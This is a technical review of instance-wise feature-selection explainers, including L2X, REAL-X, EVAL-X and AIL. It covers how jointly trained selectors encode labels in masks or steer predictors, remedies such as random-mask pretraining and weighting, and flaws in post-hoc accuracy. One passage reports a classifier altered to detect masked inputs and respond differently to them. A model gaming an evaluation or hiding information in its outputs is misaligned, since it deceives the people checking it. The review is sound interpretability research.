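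| How to draw a random mask for 784 pixels | Average number visible | How often exactly 25 are visible |
|---|---|---|
| Show each pixel with probability 1/2 | 392 | 1 in 10^189 |
| Draw a probability between 0 and 1 for each mask, then hide each pixel with that probability | 392 | 1 in 785 |
| Show each pixel with probability 25/784 | 25 | 1 in 12 |
| Show exactly 25 pixels | 25 | always |

Jethani and colleagues use the first option. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* uses the second, which makes every number of visible features from none to all equally likely. With the 11,982 training images of 3s and 8s, about 15 per pass would show exactly 25 pixels. Training on masks also takes more computation, and the paper allows up to twice as many passes for it as for training on complete inputs. To decide when to stop, it averages the loss over five fixed hiding probabilities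 from 0 to 1, so that doing well at only one mask size isn't enough.

The Shapley literature also uses other mask distributions. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* describes a method by Frye and colleagues that draws a subset S of M features with a probability based on |S|!(M−|S|−1)!/M!. If we set one feature aside and draw from the others, this makes every subset size equally likely. The study presents its own network, which uses completely random masks in pairs, as an improvement. That network also differs in how it learns which features are hidden, so any improvement can't be attributed to the mask distribution alone.

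If the number of selected features is fixed, it helps to pretrain the predictor on random masks of that size. With a penalty λ per feature, the number the selector will choose isn't known in advance, so masks of varied size are safer.

Even if every mask has exactly 25 pixels, there are about 10^47 possible masks, and the selector will not pick typical ones. Suppose that 50 pixels on the left distinguish a 3 from an 8. A good selector would take all 25 from that region, but a random mask does so about once in 10^33 draws. The masks that matter most for the explanation are therefore among those the predictor is trained on least, and it has to generalise from masks with a few useful pixels each.

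The selector can exploit this because it searches for masks that give a low loss, including any on which the predictor's errors happen to help. For example, if too little training has left the predictor likely to answer "8" whenever the visible pixels are in one corner, a selector that has seen the digit can show that corner for every 8. The mask then encodes the label, even though the two networks never developed a code together, and the predictor cannot unlearn the association because it is frozen.

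The problem is smaller when the features are larger. Chen and colleagues select four patches out of 49, which allows only 211,876 possible masks. Training would draw that many random masks in about 18 passes through the 11,982 images. The distribution also matters here, because random masks that show half of the patches on average would almost never show exactly four.

### One predictor for every mask

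Each mask poses a different prediction problem, and a single predictor has to solve all of them. A linear predictor can't do this when, for example, the label is +1 or −1 and two features are both exact copies of it. The right prediction is the label itself, whether one copy is visible or both are. A linear predictor multiplies each visible feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, so each coefficient would have to be 1 when only one copy is visible, but the two would have to sum to 1 when both are. If the three masks (either copy alone, or both) are equally common, least squares sets each coefficient to 2/3. The prediction is then 2/3 of the label when one copy is visible and 4/3 when both are, which is wrong for every mask.

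A network with hidden layers can learn to adjust for the number of visible copies. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that pretraining, unlike weighting, works better with powerful predictors. They also expect pretraining to perform poorly when features have strong joint patterns, as these two do.

Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues describe the same compromise in dynamic feature selection, where a shared predictor can be optimal on average without being close to optimal on any single subset. Updates that help with one subset can make another worse. Their alternative is a hypernetwork, a network that takes the mask and produces the parameters of a small predictor for it. They tested it on feature subsets withheld from training. On tabular data, a method with one shared predictor scored 46.6 out of 100 on average, against 64.1 for the hypernetwork and 63.1 for a learned mixture of five predictors.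 On images, the differences were much smaller, with scores of 85.0, 87.6 and 83.9 respectively. They had too few datasets to establish statistical differences between methods, but the tabular results suggest that a predictor's accuracy on familiar masks can be a bad guide to its accuracy on new ones.

Early in training, they also limit each batch to a small number of masks, because the gradients for different masks can cancel out. Bai and colleagues' selectors could in principle use a hypernetwork as the frozen predictor. It would still predict from the selected features rather than from information hidden in the mask, provided it was trained on random masks.

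### Pretraining or weighting

Bai and colleagues call pretraining complete in theory. Given an unbiased estimate of E(Y|X⊙M), training only the selector is the same as searching for their ideal mask, and they conclude that this guarantees interpretability. The guarantee is limited by their definition of the ideal mask, which allows steering. It also assumes that the predictor has come close to the true expectation, which they acknowledge may not happen when there are many features.

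Instance weighting was introduced because random-mask pretraining trains the predictor mostly on masks that no sensible selector would choose. A weighted predictor trains on the few masks that the selector currently produces, but weighting needs a constantly updated estimate of P(y|m) and stronger assumptions about how the masks arise.

The two methods also fail differently. Weighting cannot correct a perfect code between the selector and the predictor. Pretraining prevents such a code from developing, because the predictor finishes learning before there is a selector. The errors of pretraining come from insufficient training, and more data, a larger network or a better choice of random masks can reduce them.

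How hard E(Y|X⊙M) is to learn depends on the data. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, pretraining did better on reviews and weighting did better on images. To explain this, they suggest that people can often guess the sentiment of a sentence from a few random words, but can rarely guess what a picture shows from a few random pixels. A film review contains evidence of its sentiment in many places, so most random masks leave some of it visible and the predictor can learn from nearly every example. With images, even the best possible prediction is close to a guess for much of the training.

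### Random masks and frozen models in sparse attention

In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) tried random-mask training and freezing separately on a language model. The paper studies computing attention for only some positions in a text, for efficiency rather than explanation. A small network called a gate acts as the selector. For each position, it scores the others and keeps 64 out of 512. The rest of the model, with 31 million parameters, acts as the predictor and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

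The measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 37 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 37 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A soft gate reduces a position's influence, and a hard gate removes it.

| Training | Gate or mask during the test | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training without masks | None | 37.32 |
| Fresh random mask at each pass | None | 78.19 |
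| Fresh random mask at each pass | Fixed random masks | 104.43 |
| Model and gate together | Learned soft gate | 48.73 |
| Model with a random gate that never changes | The same random soft gate | 49.83 |
| Ordinary training, then freeze the model and train the gate | Learned soft gate | 37.29 |
| Ordinary training, then freeze the model and train the gate | Learned hard gate | 48.83 |

A model trained with random masks had more than twice the perplexity of one trained normally, even with the mask removed, and its attention was spread more evenly over the text. Training the gate on a frozen model worked much better. The gate got almost all of its improvement in the first 500 steps, while 50,000 steps of joint training produced a gate only 2.2% better than a random one.

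Aquino-Michaels attributes the weak result of joint training to the rest of the model, which has about 80 times as many parameters as the gate and adapts to whatever mask it receives. In a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage of learned gates over random ones shrank from 31.6 to 6.9 points of perplexity as the number of trainable attention layers rose from zero to eight. The adapted models also came to depend on the kind of mask they had trained with. When Aquino-Michaels froze the jointly trained small model and gave it a newly trained hard gate, perplexity rose to 601.6, whereas the same procedure gave 48.6 for the normally trained model.

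For explanation methods, this result supports one part of Bai and colleagues' reasoning, that a selector can learn more from a frozen predictor than from one that adapts to it. It does not test their recipe, because they first train the predictor on random masks, whereas the frozen model here had trained without masks. Aquino-Michaels also had a randomly masked model but never trained a gate on it. The experiment did not measure leakage, in which the mask conveys information about the label. Its joint training had a different problem. The model learned to perform almost equally well with any mask, so the gate's choices hardly mattered.

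The damage from random masks is a reason for caution, but it comes from a single masking scheme. If those masks kept 64 positions, the default in the experiments, the model was never trained on the full text before it was tested without a mask. This would be the coverage problem in reverse, with too few visible features in training instead of too many. Aquino-Michaels did not test mixtures of masked and unmasked passes. Drawing a new hiding probability for each mask would come close to such a mixture, since some masks would hide almost nothing.

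## The first tests of both remedies on reviews and images

In their 2021 paper, Bai and colleagues tested random-mask pretraining and instance weighting in two experiments. The first gave an attention layer four meaningless tokens and measured how much attention they received. Both remedies sharply reduced the use of these tokens to carry hidden information. The second used L2X to explain four trained classifiers, two for text and two for images. Pretraining did better on text and weighting did better on images, but each remedy scored below ordinary L2X on one dataset.

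### Attention to four meaningless tokens

The first experiment used IMDB, a standard dataset of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. Bai and colleagues added the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" to every review. The attention layer computed its weights from the whole review but could assign them only to these four tokens and the first five words. An encoder then condensed the weighted tokens into a single vector, from which the model predicted the sentiment.

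All reviews contain the same four tokens, so their presence doesn't indicate the sentiment. Only the attention on each token can differ, and the attention layer sets it with access to the full text. The first five words of a review rarely show whether the writer liked the film, so a model can lower its loss a great deal by using the four tokens to pass on information from the rest of the review.

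The researchers tried two encoders. Sum pooling adds up the weighted tokens, while a recurrent convolutional neural network (RCNN) has trainable parameters and takes word order into account. They used public GloVe word vectors and kept them fixed so that training could not build a code into them. The results are averages of ten runs, measured on the training data because the aim was to see how the models fit it.

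With pooling and no remedy, the model put 68.0% of its attention on A in positive reviews and almost none on B, C and D. In negative reviews, it put 0.1% on A and 93.4% on the other three. The split was weaker with the RCNN. The tokens kept the same roles when training started from different random weights, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the GloVe vectors. The vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three are closer to "bad". Training turned this tiny accidental difference into a code, as one round of adjustment did in the coin game.

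The difference in attention between positive and negative reviews is better evidence of leakage than high attention on meaningless tokens, which does not prove leakage by itself. Attention weights add up to 100%, so spreading them evenly over nine tokens would already put 44% on these four. The last column of this table adds up the difference over the four tokens, and its highest possible value is 200 points.

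| Encoder and training | Attention to the four tokens, positive reviews | Attention to the four tokens, negative reviews | Summed difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, no remedy | 68.3% | 93.5% | 161.0 |
| Pooling, pretraining | 6.9% | 20.6% | 22.1 |
| Pooling, weighting | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.8 |
| RCNN, no remedy | 17.0% | 85.2% | 97.8 |
| RCNN, pretraining | 2.6% | 15.7% | 13.1 |
| RCNN, weighting | 20.5% | 20.8% | 4.9 |

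Weighting almost removed the difference between the classes, but with the RCNN, attention to the four tokens in positive reviews rose slightly, from 17.0% to 20.5%. This fits the theory, because weighting only discourages masks that predict the label. It does not discourage a layer from wasting the same amount of attention on both classes. Anyone who reads the weights as an explanation would still find about a fifth of the attention on tokens that cannot matter.

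With the RCNN, pretraining left less attention on the tokens, but they still received 13 points more in negative reviews than in positive ones. With pooling, most of the difference came from C, which received 20.2% of the attention in negative reviews and 2.3% in positive ones. The frozen predictor was trained on random attention, so it should not have learned a code. Steering is a possible explanation. Pooling mixes the token vectors, and C's vector is slightly closer to "bad", so extra weight on C may push the predictor a little towards "negative". An attention layer with access to the whole review could learn to use that push.

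Bai and colleagues note that these results agree with their preference for powerful predictors in pretraining and simple ones in weighting. Pretraining left a smaller difference with the RCNN than with pooling. With weighting, the summed differences were about equal for the two predictors, but the RCNN left three times as much attention on the tokens as pooling did.

Averaging over ten runs could hide some remaining leakage. If one run used A for positive reviews and another used it for negative ones, the two codes would partly cancel out. The paper gives no figures for individual runs. It also reports attention without accuracy, so it is unclear how much less accurate the models became without the code.

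### Explaining four classifiers with L2X

In the second experiment, L2X explained convolutional neural networks that had already learned one of four two-class tasks.

| Dataset | Task | Training and test examples | Test accuracy of the explained model | Features selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 25,000 and 25,000 | 89.0% | 10 words |
| Yelp | Positive or negative business review | 560,000 and 38,000 | 95.4% | 5 words |
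| MNIST | Handwritten 3 or 8 | 11,982 and 1,984 | Over 99.8% | 25 pixels of 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pullover or shirt | 12,000 and 2,000 | 92.2% | 64 pixels of 784 |

The selector received the explained model's output along with the input. This idea came from *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by an overlapping team. They worried that a selector that sees only the input might produce masks unrelated to the model it should explain. The model already produces this output, so the method needs no extra labels, but giving the output to the selector also makes leakage easier.

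The score was post-hoc accuracy, which is how often the explained model kept its original output. For the text datasets, Bai and colleagues replaced hidden words with padding.

| Method | IMDB | Yelp | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L2X, without the output | 89.2% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| L2X with the output | 48.8% | 77.8% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| L2X with the output and pretraining | 97.1% | 99.0% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
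| L2X with the output and weighting | 94.3% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Adversarial infidelity learning (AIL) | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

On IMDB, giving the selector the model's output reduced post-hoc accuracy to about 50%, even though this information should help it find the words behind that output. The paper's example explanations suggest that this happened because the selector often picked "and", or rare words that the model's vocabulary replaces with a single marker for unknown words. A review reduced to such words is nearly blank, so the explained model presumably gave much the same answer to all of these reviews, which would match its original output about half of the time. The predictor trained with the selector could still use these words as a code for the model's output.

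Random-mask pretraining raised post-hoc accuracy by 48 points on IMDB and 21 points on Yelp. It improved on L2X with the output on three of the four datasets, but lowered the MNIST score by almost 29 points. Instance weighting improved on L2X with the output on all four.

Pretraining also did worse than plain L2X on MNIST, by 25 points. Weighting did worse than plain L2X on Yelp by only half a point, which means little without knowing how much the ten runs varied. Plain L2X had neither a remedy nor the model's output, and Bai and colleagues did not try the remedies on a selector without that output, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed.

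AIL, the strongest baseline, adds a second predictor that sees only the features the selector left out. This predictor learns to recover the explained model's output, while the selector learns to leave out only features that don't help it do so. AIL also starts from the explained model's gradients, which the other methods in the table do not use. It had the highest score on every dataset except MNIST, where weighting scored 0.8 points higher, a difference of about 16 test images.

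Bai and colleagues argue that AIL can achieve this score by giving redundant explanations. Suppose that features a and a′ are near copies, as are b and b′, and that a predicts the label slightly better than b. If a and b complement each other, a two-feature explanation should contain both. But the second predictor then receives a′ and b′ and does as well as the first. Selecting a and a′ leaves the second predictor with only the weaker pair, so AIL may select them even though they provide the same evidence.

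The scores for plain L2X and AIL on IMDB, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST match those of Liang and colleagues to the decimal place, so they were probably copied from that paper. The earlier paper averaged 20 runs. It also describes filling hidden features with zeros instead of averages, which could change the image scores, and its IMDB classifier had a slightly different accuracy, 88.6%. The fairest comparison is therefore between L2X with the output and the same method with a remedy.

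### Why text and images gave opposite results

Pretraining beat weighting by 3 points on IMDB and 11 on Yelp, but lost to it by 33 points on MNIST and 6 on Fashion-MNIST. Bai and colleagues say this is because a few random features reveal a lot about a review but very little about a picture. They add that pretraining did especially badly on MNIST because its digits are placed randomly, whereas the clothes in Fashion-MNIST are better aligned. When objects line up, the same pixel shows the same part of the object in every image, so a predictor can learn more from random pixels.

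This second point has two problems. MNIST digits are centred in their frames, so they vary mostly in handwriting. The selectors also chose 25 pixels for MNIST but 64 for Fashion-MNIST. If the random masks were the same sizes as these selections, the Fashion-MNIST predictor received more than twice as many pixels per image during pretraining. Testing several sizes on both datasets would show whether alignment or the number of pixels matters more.

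The explanation also accounts only for pretraining's trouble with images, not for weighting's poor result on Yelp. The paper's remarks on its Yelp examples suggest a possible reason. Yelp reviews are shorter than IMDB reviews, which may make it easier for the selector to infer their overall meaning and encode it in the mask. Weighting cannot correct a perfect code, and on short reviews a selector could reach one before the weights have much influence.

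The MNIST examples suggest another possible cause of the 66.3%. Plain L2X and weighting tended to select white pixels, the strokes of the digit, while pretraining tended to select black ones. Black pixels can be informative, since black where an 8 would have its left arcs is evidence of a 3. But during training, a visible black pixel may look just like a hidden one. In the post-hoc test, hidden pixels have average values, so the selected black ones stand out. The selector would then have trained on images quite different from those in the test.

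A later experiment suggests that random masks can work on this task. Ellinson and colleagues applied five explanation methods to the same pair of digits and marked the four most important patches in each image. Only their method and REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks, consistently marked the left arcs. This evidence is limited because they judged the results by eye and REAL-X differs from random-mask pretraining in other ways.

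### When the selector knows the answer

One IMDB example shows how giving the selector the model's output changes an explanation. The review discusses a film of *Macbeth* and has a negative label, but the explained model classified it as positive. Plain L2X selected the phrase "is was a vacant effort" [sic], from which the model predicted a negative label. When the selector received the model's output and was trained with either remedy, it chose words from which the model again predicted a positive label. Bai and colleagues count this as an improvement because the explanation now matches the model's prediction on the full review.

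It does agree, but it leaves out evidence that pointed the other way. On the complete review, which includes the negative phrase, the model may have been close to undecided. Post-hoc accuracy misses this because it measures only whether the predicted label stays the same. A selector gets full credit whether the selected words leave the model's confidence at 52% or raise it to 99%.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, analysed this problem for methods that build an explanation around a chosen class. They proved that if the chosen class is the true label, a few selected features can predict the label better than the complete input. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but an explanation that omits "denies" from "denies chest pain" makes the chance look like 80%. They also proved that if the chosen class is the one the model predicts,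 the explanation can make that class look more likely than the complete input justifies. A doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes would then miss findings that reduce the risk.

The same paper proves that an explanation made without the true label cannot, on average, predict that label better than the complete input does. If one appears to, the evaluation is flawed. This check cannot expose a flawed evaluation of L2X in the four-dataset experiment, because the target there is the explained model's own output. The complete input reproduces that output 100% of the time, so no explanation can score higher.

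A selector can also steer without receiving the model's output, but it then has to learn to predict that output. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues on IMDB, AIL reached a post-hoc accuracy of 92.5% without the model's output and 98.5% with it. The six-point gain could come from better explanations or from more effective steering, and post-hoc accuracy can't distinguish between them.

A selector can easily steer a predictor on film reviews because most reviews contain both praise and criticism. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) tested a selector whose only information about a classifier was its predicted label. From each review, the selector chose the words most typical of that label in the training data. The researchers then gave these words to EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random masks.

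| Words shown | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The classifier was right on 92.5% of the complete reviews. Ten words chosen only to fit the predicted label came within nine points of that, even though the predictor had never trained with the selector. This suggests that a label-aware selector could get a high score on reviews without reflecting how the model works. The result is not directly comparable with the 97.1% for pretraining on IMDB, which used a different dataset and measured agreement with a model. Running the same simple selector on IMDB would show how much of pretraining's score depends on knowledge of the explained model.

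One-sided explanations can be useful. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath mention a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing. The class of interest is the same for every molecule, so the chemist needs the evidence for that class. One-sided explanations can mislead when the class changes from case to case and readers take the selected features as a fair summary of the evidence.

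How much a method loses in practice by focusing on the predicted class also seems to vary. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath compared methods that do this with methods that try to preserve the probabilities of all classes. They scored each by how well the most important features predicted the true label, averaged over different numbers of features. Preserving all the probabilities worked better on average for heart recordings and retinal photographs, but slightly worse for hospital discharge notes. They did not test L2X.

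### How much post-hoc accuracy can show

Post-hoc accuracy relies on predictions for masked inputs, which the explained model never saw in training. Hsia and colleagues showed that such predictions may reveal little about how a model treats complete reviews. They gave a film-review classifier a detector that recognised whether the input was a complete review, only the highlighted words, or only the remaining words. For complete reviews, the classifier worked as before, with the same accuracy. For highlighted words alone, it gave full confidence to the label the detector associated with them. Even words highlighted at random then scored well. The classifier's confidence with these words was 6 points lower than with the complete review before the change and 12 points higher afterwards. Nobody tampered with the classifiers in the L2X experiment, but the result shows that a model's response to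 masked inputs can change without affecting its response to real ones.

An alternative, as in ROAR, is to train a new predictor on the selected features. Liang and colleagues reported scores for both the explained model and a new predictor, and together they suggest a leak. When they removed the second predictor from AIL but still gave the selector the model's output, the explained model kept its output on only 78.3% of IMDB reviews. A newly trained predictor recovered the output from the same selected words 99.3% of the time. Some of this difference arises because the new predictor was trained on masked reviews. But the explained model also kept its output 97.6% of the time when given only the words the selector had left out. Most of the evidence was therefore still in those words, and the new predictor had probably learned to infer the output from the mask itself.

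This version of AIL closely resembles L2X with the output, yet L2X scored 48.8% on the same dataset. One difference is that the explained model's gradients still guided AIL initially. The two scores also suggest that post-hoc accuracy is a poor measure of how much information a selector leaks. Once the predictor uses the mask as a code, it matters little which words make up that code, so the explained model's response to them depends partly on chance.

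Results can also depend on whether the test keeps the selected features or removes them. On Fashion-MNIST, Liang and colleagues compared AIL with CXPlain, a method that learns to predict how much removing each feature raises the loss. Given only the selected pixels, the explained model kept its original output 97.8% of the time for AIL and 59.7% for CXPlain. With those pixels removed, the figures were 66.7% for AIL and 16.5% for CXPlain. The output therefore depended much more on the pixels CXPlain selected, even though AIL's pixels were much better at preserving it on their own.

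Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the right measure depends on what the reader is supposed to learn from the explanation, so the choice needs a justification. Bai and colleagues reported only the score for keeping the selected features. That score suits their definition of a good explanation, but a different test could have ranked the two remedies differently.

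The L2X experiment also had no human readers. Earlier and later studies did, with similar results for plain L2X on IMDB. Liang and colleagues asked 20 Tencent employees to judge 500 reviews from ten selected words each. The employees agreed with the model on 93.0% of reviews for AIL and 83.5% for L2X, close to the 84.4% that Chen and colleagues had found. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), 30 students judged 50 reviews from ten words each. Excluding reviews they found neutral, the students were right 83.0% of the time with L2X and 90.1% with the paper's own method.

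A similar test of the two remedies would detect a selector that shows the word "and" and padding, because people could not guess the sentiment from those. It would not detect steering, because someone who sees ten words of praise will say the review is positive, whatever else it contains.

To detect steering or a missing control-flow feature, researchers need data whose labels follow a known rule, so they can compare the selected features with the correct ones. Neither of the 2021 experiments tested L2X on such data. Ellinson and colleagues did in 2026 and found that plain L2X selected the control-flow feature in only about 58% of cases, although that feature was relevant in every case. They did not test L2X with pretraining or weighting.

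The figures for both remedies come from one team, and there seems to be no published replication of either experiment as of December 2026. The single-pixel test of L2X by Jethani and colleagues independently supports the diagnosis. When EVAL-X replaced L2X's own predictor, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

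## REAL-X: training the selector and a random-mask predictor side by side

Jethani and colleagues tested L2X on all ten digits of MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on complete images.

The researchers chose L2X's one-pixel budget by trying budgets from 1 to 200 pixels and keeping the smallest whose accuracy stayed within 5% of the model with complete images. This is a sensible way to get short explanations from a selector whose masks carry no hidden information, but if the masks do carry it, the procedure favours whichever budget encodes that information best.

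"Have We Learned to Explain?" (2021) proves that training the selector and predictor jointly rewards masks that encode the prediction. It also introduces REAL-X, a training method that removes this reward, and EVAL-X, which tests explanations from any selector.

### A mask for every class

According to the first lemma, the optimal solution under joint training shows at most one feature per example. The proof is mostly a counting argument, and it assumes that the input fully determines the label and that there are at least as many features as classes. With D features, D masks show exactly one feature and one mask shows none, and these D + 1 masks are enough to give each class its own. The selector infers the class from the full input and produces the matching mask, and the predictor recovers the class from the mask. The predictions are perfect, so no other solution can have a lower prediction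 loss, and any solution that shows more features has a higher penalty.

For MNIST, this gives 785 masks for ten digits. The code that shows the fewest pixels leaves every image of one digit blank and assigns a different pixel to each of the other nine digits, so it shows fewer than one pixel per image on average.

The same counting argument applies when the input leaves the label uncertain, because each mask can stand for a full set of class probabilities, such as "70% a 4, 30% a 9". There are 307,721 ways to show at most two of 784 pixels, so the choice of pixels can convey the selector's uncertainty very precisely even if the predictor ignores the pixels' values.

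### Why joint training hides control-flow features

The lemma about control-flow features assumes a decision tree in which each leaf has a distinct set of relevant features. To prove it, Jethani and colleagues compare two selectors. The first shows every feature that matters for an example, including the control-flow features, and the second shows only the leaf's features. Both allow perfect estimates of the label probabilities, because a predictor can tell from the set of visible features which leaf applies. The second selector shows fewer features, so it has the lower total loss for any positive penalty per feature.

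The proof establishes that the complete explanation has a higher loss than showing the leaf's features. It does not prove that showing the leaf's features minimizes a joint selector's loss, and the counting argument suggests that a code with even fewer features could have a lower loss.

Ellinson and colleagues later dropped the condition about distinct leaves. If a feature matters only through the range it falls in, a selector can use a blank to signal one of those ranges, as with the temperature in the café example. The selector can therefore omit the feature at least as often as its most common range occurs. If only the feature's sign matters, and positive and negative are equally likely, the selector can omit it in at least half of all cases.

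### Two losses and one predictor

REAL-X keeps the selector and predictor of joint training but gives each its own loss:

predictor loss = −log q(y | x⊙r)

selector loss = −log q(y | x⊙m) + λ · (number of visible features)

Here q is the same predictor in both lines, m is a mask from the selector, and r is a random mask that shows each feature with probability one half. The predictor's parameters change only to reduce the first loss, and the selector's only to reduce the second. A training step has four parts:

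1. Take a batch of examples.
2. For each example, toss a fair coin for every feature to make r, and draw m from the selector's probabilities.
3. Update the predictor on the inputs masked with r.
4. Update the selector according to how well the predictor does on the inputs masked with m.

REAL-X never updates the predictor on the selector's masks, so the predictor cannot learn a code from them. Like pretraining, REAL-X is still vulnerable to steering, which later sections cover.

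Because the two networks train together, the selector at first learns from a poor predictor. This does little harm, because the predictor is learning a target that does not depend on the selector. When Jethani and colleagues trained the predictor fully before the selector, the EVAL-X scores on three synthetic datasets changed by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

REAL-X trains with hard masks, which gradients can't pass through. The selector could still learn by sampling masks and making those that score well more likely, but these updates are very noisy. REAL-X therefore uses REBAR, an estimator that subtracts the score of a soft version of each mask from the score of the hard one. The two scores are similar, so this removes much of the noise, and a correction term keeps the estimate unbiased.

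Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that fill hidden features with zero. On MNIST, it may therefore have the same problem as pretraining, where a black pixel is hard to distinguish from a hidden one.

### EVAL-X

EVAL-X is a separate predictor trained on random masks. Researchers give it the features a selector has chosen and measure how well it predicts the label. A selector that encodes the label in its mask scores well with its own predictor but badly with EVAL-X.

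Jethani, in *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X*, explains the need for EVAL-X with pictures of dogs and cats. Suppose a selector shows one pixel on the left of every dog picture and one on the right of every cat picture. A new model trained on these masked pictures, as in ROAR, would learn to identify the animal from the pixel's position and give the explanations a high score. EVAL-X is trained with random masks, which show pixels on the left equally often for dogs and cats, so their position doesn't indicate which animal is in the picture.

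Jethani and colleagues tested how closely EVAL-X approximates the true label probabilities, using synthetic data with 11 features, which allow 2,048 masks. They trained a separate model for each mask and scored each selector's choices with the model for the chosen mask. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

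EVAL-X always gave lower scores than the separate models, by between 0.001 and 0.027. It ranked the selectors in the same order except on one dataset, where INVASE and L2X swapped the bottom two places. So EVAL-X works well with 11 features. The check was possible only because there were so few features, and it does not establish how accurate EVAL-X is with 784 pixels.

EVAL-X could also help choose among jointly trained models, by keeping the version with the highest score. Jethani and colleagues warn against relying on this. If the optimum of joint training is a code, the procedure works only if training fails to reach that optimum.

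### Synthetic data with a known control-flow feature

The three synthetic datasets, S1 to S3, each have 11 independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^u), where u follows one of three formulas:

- A: u = x₁x₂
- B: u = x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4
- C: u = −10 sin(0.2x₇) + |x₈| + x₉ + e^(−x₁₀) − 2.4

The control-flow feature x₁₁ determines which formula applies. S1 uses A when x₁₁ is negative and B otherwise. S2 switches between A and C in the same way, and S3 between B and C. A correct explanation always includes x₁₁, plus the two features in formula A or the four in B or C, whichever applies.

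The researchers trained on 10,000 examples and tested on another 10,000. They compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, a control they built. BASE-X has the same penalty and gradient estimator as REAL-X but trains its predictor on the selector's masks, so any difference between the two should come from REAL-X's random masks. Each cell gives the results for S1, S2 and S3 in that order.

| | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
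|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often x₁₁ was selected (%) | 100, 100, 100 | 24.3, 31.2, 61.5 | 41.1, 47.2, 37.6 | 35.0, 24.5, 27.2 |
| Relevant features that were selected (%) | 98.4, 96.7, 93.5 | 78.5, 81.1, 81.0 | 80.6, 80.4, 86.3 | 84.7, 75.6, 83.5 |
| Selected features that were irrelevant (%) | 10.7, 6.3, 2.6 | 22.0, 20.2, 19.0 | 1.3, 3.1, 1.1 | 1.3, 1.6, 1.1 |
| AUROC with the method's own predictor | 0.782, 0.805, 0.875 | 0.752, 0.790, 0.852 | 0.803, 0.806, 0.886 | 0.799, 0.805, 0.886 |
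| AUROC with EVAL-X | 0.774, 0.804, 0.873 | 0.742, 0.771, 0.848 | 0.740, 0.783, 0.868 | 0.762, 0.773, 0.867 |

REAL-X selected x₁₁ every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. The comparison with BASE-X is the most informative because it rules out the penalty and the gradient estimator as explanations for the difference.

x₁₁ accounts for nearly all of the relevant features that INVASE missed in S3. Every S3 example has five relevant features, so omitting x₁₁ in 62.4% of cases lowers the share of relevant features selected by 12.5 points, out of the 13.7 points that INVASE missed in total. Ellinson and colleagues found the same when they reran INVASE on these datasets in 2026. In their runs, adding x₁₁ wherever INVASE had left it out would have raised the share of relevant features it selected to at least 99.8%.

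L2X's results depend partly on its fixed budget. On S1 and S2 the budget was four features, so L2X could not have selected all five relevant ones when formula B or C applied. On S3 the budget was five and four features were enough to cover either formula, so L2X had one place free, which it gave to x₁₁ in 61.5% of cases. Jethani and colleagues point out that nothing in L2X favors or discourages selecting the control-flow feature when there is room to spare.

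None of the joint methods came close to the best code. With 11 features, there are 12 masks that show at most one feature. A selector could use them to signal 12 levels of probability, at a much lower penalty than showing two to four features. Yet INVASE and BASE-X mostly showed the right features for each formula. They seem to have learned the easy leak, in which relevant features also reveal the branch, but not the lower-penalty one. A better optimiser could therefore make the explanations from joint training worse.

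REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE on all three datasets. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that its predictor work with random masks. A lower penalty per selected feature may also have contributed, since it makes it easier for an irrelevant feature to be selected. They tuned the penalty, λ, separately for each method to maximise the accuracy of its own predictor, and the value for REAL-X was a quarter to a half of the value for INVASE. Results at equal penalties, or at equal numbers of visible features, would separate the two causes.

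The 2026 rerun confirmed the main result. Over 20 runs on each dataset, REAL-X again had perfect median accuracy on x₁₁, while INVASE selected it in about 51% of cases. REAL-X made somewhat more false selections than in 2021, at rates of 15%, 9% and 4%. Ellinson and colleagues also found that its predictor's accuracy fell quickly as they raised λ and fewer features remained visible. They suggest that the predictor handles such sparse masks poorly because it was trained with half of the features visible on average.

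### What EVAL-X misses on these datasets

The explanations differ more than the EVAL-X scores indicate. On S1, EVAL-X's accuracy was nearly the same with features selected by REAL-X (68.6%), BASE-X (68.5%) and L2X (68.4%). But REAL-X selected x₁₁ in every case, while BASE-X selected it in 35% of cases and L2X in 24%.

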